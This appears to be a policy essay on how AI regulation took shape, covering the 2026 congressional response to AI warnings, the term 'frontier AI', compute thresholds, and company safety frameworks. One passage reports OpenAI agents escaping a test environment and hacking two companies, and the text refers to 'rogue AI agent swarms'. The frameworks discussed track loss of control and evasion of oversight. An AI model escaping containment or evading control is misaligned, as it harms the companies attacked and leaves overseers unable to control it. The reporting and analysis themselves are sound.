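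Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure how much capture there is, but their catalogue is a useful list of things to look for. They also count a company's disregard of existing law as a capture mechanism, although a firm that breaks a privacy law has not necessarily influenced lawmakers. The articles end in March 2025, so they don't cover the company heads' calls for regulation in 2026.

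### Media coverage

Reporters need someone to explain a difficult subject, and companies have people ready to do it. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,000 articles on AI in which corporate figures were by far the most quoted and no civil society voice was among the top 25. In another study they cite, 67 percent of the *New York Times*' quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6 percent from civil society. Reporters tended to call the company representatives experts and the civil society voices sceptics.

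Opinion pages can look quite different. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion articles that were really about AI. Academics had written 31 of them, people in companies 15 and politicians 14. The researchers then sorted the articles by the kind of risk at the centre of the argument:

- 32 made no core argument about risk
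- 31 dealt with short-term risks, such as racial bias in police facial recognition
- 11 dealt with long-term or existential risks

In the Swedish sample, academics alone wrote eight of the 11 articles on long-term risk, and politicians wrote none. A single mathematician wrote four of the 11. Computer scientists wrote 15 of the academics' articles, none of them about long-term risk.

Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite is leading the debate. Their data show that academics write more of the articles, but not whether a minister read them or whether they changed readers' minds. An effect on law would also be hard to find in Sweden, because its main AI legislation comes from the European Union. The numbers are small and slightly inconsistent, since the paper reports 14 articles by politicians but its breakdown by type of risk adds up to 12. Still, the study is a useful check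 on the assumption that talk of extinction crowded out everything else after ChatGPT appeared, because articles on short-term risk increased faster.

The paper also cites a classic finding from agenda-setting research that news coverage has more influence on which issues people think about than on their opinions about those issues. Events in the United States in the summer and autumn of 2026 tested this on a large scale.

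### From a petition to a White House lunch

In the "Pacing the Frontier" petition of 28 July, AI laboratory employees asked Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The petition came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman, who heads OpenAI, told reporters on Capitol Hill that the company had helped to shape the petition's language and that he had discussed the need for a slowdown with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He was thus using a briefing, a petition and the press at the same time. But the petition asked for an agreement between countries, which no congressional committee could deliver.

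On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had not been a prominent voice before, and news outlets disagreed on how long he had worked at the company, with Axios reporting four months and a Fortune headline saying three years. Yet 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Support from senior colleagues probably helped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

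Members of Congress reacted within hours. On 9 September Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI. By 11 September dozens of members had demanded urgent action, most of them Democrats, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Their remedies had little in common:

- Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his existing bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems.
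- Senator Bernie Sanders announced legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee of both parties.
- Nathaniel Moran, the Republican co-author of Lieu's bill, said that AI needed to flourish and asked for deliberate policymaking.

House leaders showed no such urgency. The House had four working days left before a six-week recess for the midterm elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres. Some Democrats were doubtful too. The senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, because it would spare their own staff from learning about AI.

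Over the following weekend the heads of the AI companies appeared to agree that they wanted regulation. Gold and Wu (2026) reported on Monday 14 September, in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, that Congress had no consensus. Johnson had told CNN the day before that he favoured a "partnership" with the companies and that Congress should not smother innovation. On Monday President Trump dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax and said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

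On 15 September, with House Democrats due to discuss AI in private, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on a bill they had introduced. They wanted a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In a letter to congressional leaders, they based their case on "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites and systems (quoted in Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two House members from different parties were also promoting a broader bill, the Frontier Act. Sanders had arranged for experts to brief his fellow senators the next day.

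Two weeks later Trump hosted a White House lunch for company heads including Amodei, Huang and Zuckerberg. He and the executives then signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", under which each company is responsible for developing its own technology safely and laws might follow "over time". Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports this alongside an attempt to pass an AI bill in the Senate on the same day, 29 September. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board with power to set binding standards, and required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, saying that the bill gave the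 board too much authority and that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws.

Cruz added that he was working on a bill about catastrophic AI risk with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), bills on subjects from copyright to kill switches were still in committee after the midterms, and members were planning for the Congress that convenes in January. Democrats will control both houses, as the law firm WilmerHale noted in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. Several Democrats had promised in September to make AI a priority if they won.

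The timing leaves little doubt that Coxon's post moved AI up the agenda, but it had much less influence on the proposed remedies. Lieu's bill, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the Frontier Act already existed, and members turned to them when the subject became urgent. The post may not explain all of the activity either. Judging by Hawley and Blumenthal's letter, the hacking incidents alone might have persuaded them. The warning reached more people than most legislation does, but the president and the Speaker did not want to act on it, and it did not produce a law.

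### The charge of capture and the reply to it

Critics often describe the company heads' access to government as regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues define the term more strictly than most of those critics, counting a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Someone who cares most about innovation and someone who cares most about preventing harm may disagree about whether the same law is a case of capture.

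In the classic account of regulatory capture, established firms seek strict rules to keep competitors out. People who suspect the motives of Amodei or Altman usually have this in mind, but most of the interviewees worried that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That argument is good for companies that train the largest models but weaker for smaller firms that adapt or deploy them. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, though they spoke before any American law on frontier models existed.

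The charge is also useful to people who oppose regulation. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations by corporate figures, including those by Marc Andreessen and by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Both had an interest in looser rules. Trump made a related argument in his post of 14 September, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

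Having a motive for making this argument does not make it wrong, and there are serious versions of it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from AI may expose it to capture, because they depend on the dominant companies for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the danger of capture as one argument against a central AI regulator. It adds that lawyers, media companies, universities and the healthcare industry would also try to influence such a body, because they have incomes to protect from AI.

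These are good reasons to design a regulator carefully, with its own experts and open records, but weaker reasons to have no regulator. Companies that write and enforce their own rules have more control than they could get by influencing an agency. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, made this point on 29 September when he asked whether companies approaching the largest stock market flotations in history would voluntarily put safety before shareholders' profit.

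The events of that day do not clearly support the charge of capture either. The voluntary commitment suited the companies and followed a private lunch with their heads. But Johnson and Trump had both rejected new rules two weeks earlier, so their own views explain the outcome at least as well as the lunch does. Some guests had also asked for more than they got, including Amodei, who had called for compulsory testing in June. The companies were not united behind one alternative, either. In mid-September OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the bipartisan talks in Cruz's committee, according to Gold and Wu, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that they would let the industry police itself.

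## How "frontier AI" became the thing that is regulated

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. By September it had renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it hosted 28 countries and the European Union at a summit on the risks of frontier AI. California now imposes duties on developers of "frontier models", and New York will from January 2027. The people who gave the term its present meaning were mostly researchers and policy staff, some of them at AI companies, rather than the company heads whose essays get the most attention.

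### The term before and after July 2023

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society at University College London, wrote in October 2023 that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI". Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* gives the same origin. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog history of the phrase, searched news databases and found uses from 2018, several in Chinese sources. In March 2018, *China Daily* reported that the country would train experts for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". The earliest academic article in the search, from 2019, was about medicine. In these texts, "frontier" meant little more than "new".

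In 2023 the word acquired a connection with danger. On 6 July Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The paper's 24 authors gave these affiliations:

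- **AI developers:** OpenAI (four authors), Google DeepMind (two), Microsoft (one) and Cohere For AI (one)
- **Policy and research organisations:** the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Center for a New American Security, the Brookings Institution, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Convergence Analysis, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, the Andrew W. Marshall Foundation, the Vector Institute and the Collective Intelligence Project
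- **Universities:** Cambridge, Harvard, Toronto, Virginia, Washington, and California, Los Angeles
- **Law firm:** Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld

Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and another author had contributed as an OpenAI contractor. According to a note in the paper, neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorse all of it.

Anderljung and colleagues thought these models needed their own rules for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly to people who remove the safeguards. They proposed safety standards, compulsory registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. They left out narrow systems, even dangerous ones, which they thought more targeted laws would suit better. Their example was a drug-discovery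 system that found more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for toxic ones. They also wrote that no model then in use appeared to have the dangerous capabilities they meant, and that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to apply.

Twenty days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. A Fortune article, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023), called it possibly the first true AI lobby. The joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, dropped danger from the definition and described frontier models as large models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Read literally, this definition excluded every existing model, and therefore every company from membership, because the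 Forum admitted only organisations that develop and deploy frontier models. That month Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, dismissed "frontier model" as an "undefinable moving-target term" that kept existing models out of regulation.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the summit's scope published on 26 September, defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Adding "match" brought the models behind ChatGPT and its rivals into the category, which answered part of Strait's objection. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* (2023), a later discussion paper, excluded AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and the image generator DALL·E 3, because they perform a narrower range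 of tasks.

The government chose two risks for the summit: misuse, for example in a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control. It wrote that it did not mean to minimise misinformation, bias or mass automation, but that existing bodies such as the OECD and each country's own policy process could deal with them better. In Britain, that policy process meant a recent white paper on AI regulation. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, pointed out that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes". Stilgoe suggested that the summit could also have covered deepfake abuse, labour rights, privacy and the risks to people who make a living from creative work.

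The summit had room for only about 100 participants. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in a letter that it had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" (Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, 2023). Connected by Data, a campaign group, had coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. The signatories, quoted by UNI Global Union, objected that frontier systems were "built by the very same corporations" that now wanted to shape the rules. Some civil society groups did attend, and they issued their own call for regulation of well-established harms, such as those caused by software that sets workers' pay or decides who receives benefits (AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*).

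The narrow scope also had defenders. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, found it understandable because the newest systems raise their own problems, but said governments should not neglect older ones. Michael Frank, then a fellow at the Washington think tank CSIS, reports in its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that British officials justified the agenda by pointing to international forums that already handled other AI issues. Nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia and Kenya, belonged to none of the main forums. The existing forums gave a government that wanted to add something new a reason to pick a narrow subject, whatever the companies preferred.

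*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is broader than the scope document. It begins with AI in housing, employment, health and justice, and it describes bias, privacy and human rights as "critically important". Two critics of the "safety" theme therefore wrote in The Conversation that their worries had been "somewhat misplaced", though they found the list of concerns badly organised. But the declaration sets out a programme of work only for frontier risks: shared evidence, risk-based national policies, testing tools and a research network.

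The institutions that came out of the summit also focused on the frontier. Britain created an AI Safety Institute to evaluate frontier systems, and Bengio agreed to lead a report on their capabilities and risks, which became the international report whose classification of evidence California adopted. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten company names, from Amazon Web Services to xAI, as participants in the second-day session on testing. China, which had joined the declaration, was not listed. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues object that voluntary commitments and light-touch institutes were a meagre result for an event that politicians had presented as a historic turning point.

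### What a compute threshold measures

A law needs a more definite test than "most advanced". The one that most drafters have chosen is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The unit is a single operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. During training, a computer passes text through the model in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token it performs about two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) to predict what comes next, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. This gives a rule of thumb:

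training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. That is more than three times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's threshold of 10^26. A model of that size would have to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds.

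The rule is approximate. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those parameters count. The rule also covers only the first stage of training, while SB 53 also counts later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. If the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model spent a further 7 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, the total would pass 10^26.

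### Where the lawmakers drew their lines

| Rule | Compute line | Other tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Lower line for models built mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission can designate other models, and developers can contest the presumption | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26, including later training | Further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
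| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Further duties for developers with high revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | None | Classified test of cyber capabilities | In force, voluntary |

Similar compute thresholds have quite different legal effects. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers of models above its threshold to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

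In the European Union, the compute threshold creates only a presumption. The legal category is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which covers models with "high-impact capabilities". Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers may argue that their model lacks them, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission must also change the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, and a recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces calls the figure "initial". The act defines systemic risk broadly. The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes a significant effect on the European market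 that comes simply from a model's reach.

California's requirements depend on both computing power and revenue. In the text that AGORA reproduces, every developer above 10^26 operations must publish a basic report on each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Revenue indicates whether a company can afford to comply rather than how dangerous its model is. A start-up with billions in investment and few customers could train a model as capable as Anthropic's and have to disclose much less to the public.

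New York began with a different test. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing (A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). It also covered smaller models trained on the output of such a model at a cost of more than $5 million. An amendment of 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) brought the law close to California's. The amended law defines large developers by revenue instead of spending on computing (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Companies that only use other firms' models, or build products on them, have no duties under it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

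### The four tests of influence

The term "frontier AI" does well on all four tests. The July paper and the Forum's announcement came before the taskforce's new name, the summit and the state laws. The wording also recurs. When the government renamed the taskforce, it described models with dangerous capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security", a phrase that Making Science Public matches to a blog post by three of the paper's authors. The summit's definition is closer to the Forum's. The AI Act, which followed in 2024, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This is much the same idea as the one agreed at Bletchley, though the European category does not have "frontier" in its name.

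The British government acknowledged in the scope document that its definition built on those of "civil society and corporate actors", and that its representatives had begun discussions with leading frontier AI organisations in September. The main rival explanation is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made the most capable models an obvious subject for any government. That explains the interest in large models but not the choice of the term "frontier AI". Officials already had a usable term, "foundation model", and had named a taskforce after it. They then switched to a term that companies and researchers had just redefined.

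The number is harder to attribute. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10^26 only as an example, and the White House adopted the same figure less than four months later. That is consistent with influence, but independent reasoning explains the federal threshold about as well. Anyone who wanted a simple threshold, set at a power of ten above every model then in use, would have arrived at 10^26 without reading the paper.

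The origins of the state laws are easier to trace. SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" to train. Biden's order uses the same phrase, whereas Anderljung and colleagues wrote "FLOP". SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, had also used the phrase and paired it with a cost of $100 million. New York first enacted the same pair. Drafters evidently copied from earlier legal texts. Once a number is in a legal text, later legislators can adopt it without meeting the people who proposed it or reconsidering their reasons.

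The AI Act's threshold is evidence against a simple story of company influence. It is ten times lower than the paper's example, and it was still 10^25 in the version of the act consolidated in July 2026, although people interviewed about industry lobbying described attempts to raise it. In California, industry was divided over SB 53. A California State Assembly analysis lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, along with labour and civil society groups, and lists two trade associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, among its opponents.

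### Regulating the model or its use

The case for regulating the model rests largely on how few organisations can build one. Anderljung and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 10^26 operations would cost close to $100 million or more. A regulator could therefore watch a handful of companies, all of which could afford to comply, and leave university laboratories alone. Developers also plan their computing budgets, so they know before training starts whether a rule will apply, whereas nobody can yet reliably predict a model's dangerous abilities at that stage. Early intervention matters most for models with published weights, since a developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

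One argument for regulating use is that many harms depend on what someone does with a system. In a speech on the first day of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether it was not "existential" for an old man to lose his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm. CSIS reads this as a diplomatic version of the critics' complaint. Such an algorithm may have taken a tiny fraction of 10^25 operations to train. Measuring that computation would not reveal the fault, but a rule requiring insurers to check such decisions would. The EU has rules of this kind for high-risk uses, as well as rules for models.

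The two approaches suit different dangers. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon will ignore a rule about permitted uses, so a safeguard in the model may be one of the few that can work. An insurer or employer is easy to identify and can be held to rules about how it treats people. Anderljung and colleagues presented frontier regulation as one part of a wider set of policies, and wrote that the risks of existing systems needed urgent attention.

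Improving efficiency is a more serious problem for compute thresholds because it weakens them even against the dangers they are suited to. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched with about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below even the European threshold. Better methods are therefore a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because it lets more developers cross it with models that are no longer remarkable. Faster hardware alone undid the American export controls of the 1990s.

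Anderljung and colleagues foresaw the erosion and suggested a threshold that falls automatically as new models do better on standard tests. They also pointed out that someone could take an open model from just below the threshold and train it further. They wrote that if millions of people could one day build such models, governments might do better to regulate use and strengthen defences. California's legislature similarly acknowledged in a finding in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and require another law. The state's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, and must favour simple tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

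The current federal definition avoids the problem of efficiency by measuring ability directly, but it has none of those three qualities. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily submit "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days of government examination before wider release. The order doesn't define the term and instead tells agencies to do so through classified tests of what a model can do in cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Federal policy still uses the word "frontier" after a change of president, but the definition no longer includes a compute threshold and the only danger it covers is cyber operations.

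The administration completed the framework for these reviews in August but had not released it by 10 September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026)). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and found that it was still unclear which models it covered. A developer can work out from its training plans whether California's law will apply to a model, but Linklaters' *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* warns clients that developers may not know the federal order's criteria at all.

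## How company safety frameworks fixed the list of dangers

A compute threshold determines only which models a law covers. Most of the dangers that today's laws require developers to look for had already appeared in company safety frameworks. In these published policies, a developer names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and says what it will do if it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By late 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

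### From a capability to a safeguard

Most of the companies follow the same steps, though their terms differ. They name a capability, define levels of it, test models for those levels and apply safeguards when a model reaches one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, sets three levels for help with biological and chemical weapons. At the lowest level, a model offers little more help than a search engine. At the middle level, it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. At the highest level, it lets an expert develop a dangerous new agent, or completes the whole engineering process without a human.

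OpenAI first runs automated tests that measure rough proxies for these abilities. A low score can rule a level out, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it, so the company may then bring in experts and outside evaluators. If the model has reached a level, OpenAI adds safeguards and releases the model only once the company judges the remaining risk acceptable. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an "alert threshold" below each critical level to give warning before a model reaches it. Google DeepMind may also judge that a release adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

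The hardest step is deciding whether a test result means that a model has reached a level. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that its levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such trials end.

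Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded to this uncertainty by treating some models as if they had crossed a level. This is a sensible precaution, but a company can take it only for dangers for which it has set a level, so it matters a great deal which dangers are on the list.

### Where the list came from

The list of dangers predates the company frameworks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023, proposed testing models for nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattack, weapons acquisition, persuasion, political strategy and self-proliferation. A Google DeepMind team led the paper, and its co-authors included Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, gave four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing personalised disinformation,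 carrying out cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation".

President Biden's executive order followed on 30 October. Its definition of covered models named three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber operations, and the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The order's drafters left disinformation out of the definition and changed only one word of that last phrase. The near-identical wording is much better evidence of influence than the shared figure of 10^26 operations.

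At that point neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had published a framework. Anthropic's first policy, published six weeks before the order, set stricter safeguards for models that could contribute to catastrophic misuse or had a low level of autonomy. OpenAI issued a trial version of its framework in December 2023, which tracked cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. Google DeepMind's first version, dated 17 May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Anthropic says its policy encouraged the other two and that they arrived "within a few months", although Google DeepMind's came eight months after Anthropic's.

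The frameworks spread further through the AI summit in Seoul, which began four days after Google DeepMind published its framework. At the summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments did not specify which dangers the thresholds should cover. A company without a framework could consult the three that already existed, all of which dealt with misuse and autonomy. Ministers in Seoul also issued a statement that gave chemical and biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight as examples of severe risk.

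### What the companies added and dropped

The companies have revised their lists several times since then, and not always in the same direction. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Its *Preparedness Framework* now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* described the change as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most." OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it meets all five of the company's criteria, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

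These criteria suit an engineered epidemic. A campaign that gradually changes what voters believe is hard to measure and unlikely to meet the last criterion, however many people it reaches. OpenAI could drop persuasion without finding it harmless. It said it would deal with persuasion through other means, such as investigating misuse and restricting the use of its products for political campaigning.

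Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework. The category covers misuse of highly manipulative models that could cause large-scale harm. Google DeepMind (2025) said the addition grew out of its own research on manipulation, but it also came two months after the European Union's Code of Practice had made manipulation one of the risks developers must always assess. Either could explain the addition. Two leading companies had assessed much the same technology in the same year and disagreed about whether persuasion belonged on the list, so the evidence alone did not settle the question.

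Anthropic has changed its mind about which abilities matter most. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, at the level it had first considered, did not require stricter safeguards. It kept that ability as a reason for further testing and added a threshold for automated AI research, which might advance AI faster than anyone could evaluate it. In 2025 its weapons thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the 8 July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they cover only chemical and biological weapons, and there is no threshold for cyberattack.

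### How discrimination left the compulsory list

Developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily use the European Union's Code of Practice to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Bengio chaired one of the working groups, and Markus Anderljung, the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair of another. These roles are the kind of documented route that the tests of influence require, although industry, civil society and other experts commented on every draft.

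The third draft, from March 2025, moved discrimination from the risks developers had to assess to those they could choose to assess. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* objected that the optional list was "shockingly broad". The list included risks to critical infrastructure, privacy, the environment, financial stability and democratic processes, as well as child sexual abuse material.

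The argument for the change rested on the drafters' interpretation of "systemic risk", which requires a risk to arise from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. On that reading, discrimination does not qualify, because a much older and weaker system can also reject job applicants because of their ethnicity. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) disputed this interpretation, pointing out that the act's definition of systemic risk includes risks to fundamental rights. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) added that developers will build a wide range of applications on these models, so the models' scale alone will amplify existing harms. For example, bias in a model that underlies a thousand hiring tools affects everyone who applies through any of them, not just one employer's applicants.

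The act's definition mentions both high-impact capabilities and a model's reach, so both sides can cite it. The chairs kept their position in a statement accompanying the final text, which appears with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They urged the Commission to apply the obligations only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Their position follows naturally from the decision to regulate frontier models. A rule that covers only the most capable models, and counts only the harms that those models alone can do, leaves out any harm that ordinary systems also cause, however common.

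The draft was also criticised from the other side. *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary on the website of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, complained that the drafters had written in "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" and so disadvantaged smaller organisations.

The final Code, published in July 2025, requires developers to assess four risks in every case: CBRN threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Discrimination is still partly covered, because developers must also consider wider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society when they identify a model's systemic risks, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). But developers decide which of these wider risks to take further, and at least one large developer, OpenAI, has added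 none. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as its public summary for the Code, covers only the four compulsory risks.

### The dangers in the current documents

Anthropic also has a compliance framework for SB 53, separate from its voluntary policy. The company says this framework covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control.

| Document | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Manipulation |
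|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, voluntary policy (July 2026) | Chemical and biological | No threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, voluntary policy (April 2025) | Chemical and biological | Yes | Under research | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind, framework (April 2026) | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, compliance framework (December 2025) | CBRN | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, compliance framework | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Within loss of control | Yes, but no levels |
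| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Within loss of control | Yes |
| California SB 53 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| US Executive Order 14409 (2026) | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Weapons, cyberattack and loss of control recur in the Californian and New York laws and in the EU Code, but the company lists and the legal lists differ. All three companies track automated AI research in their voluntary policies, but no law makes it a separate category. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that a proposal for legislation by Anthropic (2026) would do so. Amodei's June essay would too.

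### How the law and the frameworks shape each other

SB 53 and the EU Code both require developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks. Under the Code, each signatory must also keep its framework up to date and notify the EU's AI Office. It chooses its own risk levels and criteria for acceptable risk, but has to describe and justify them. SB 53 also lets developers choose the levels. A company that breaks the commitments in its framework can face a fine under the law, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill.

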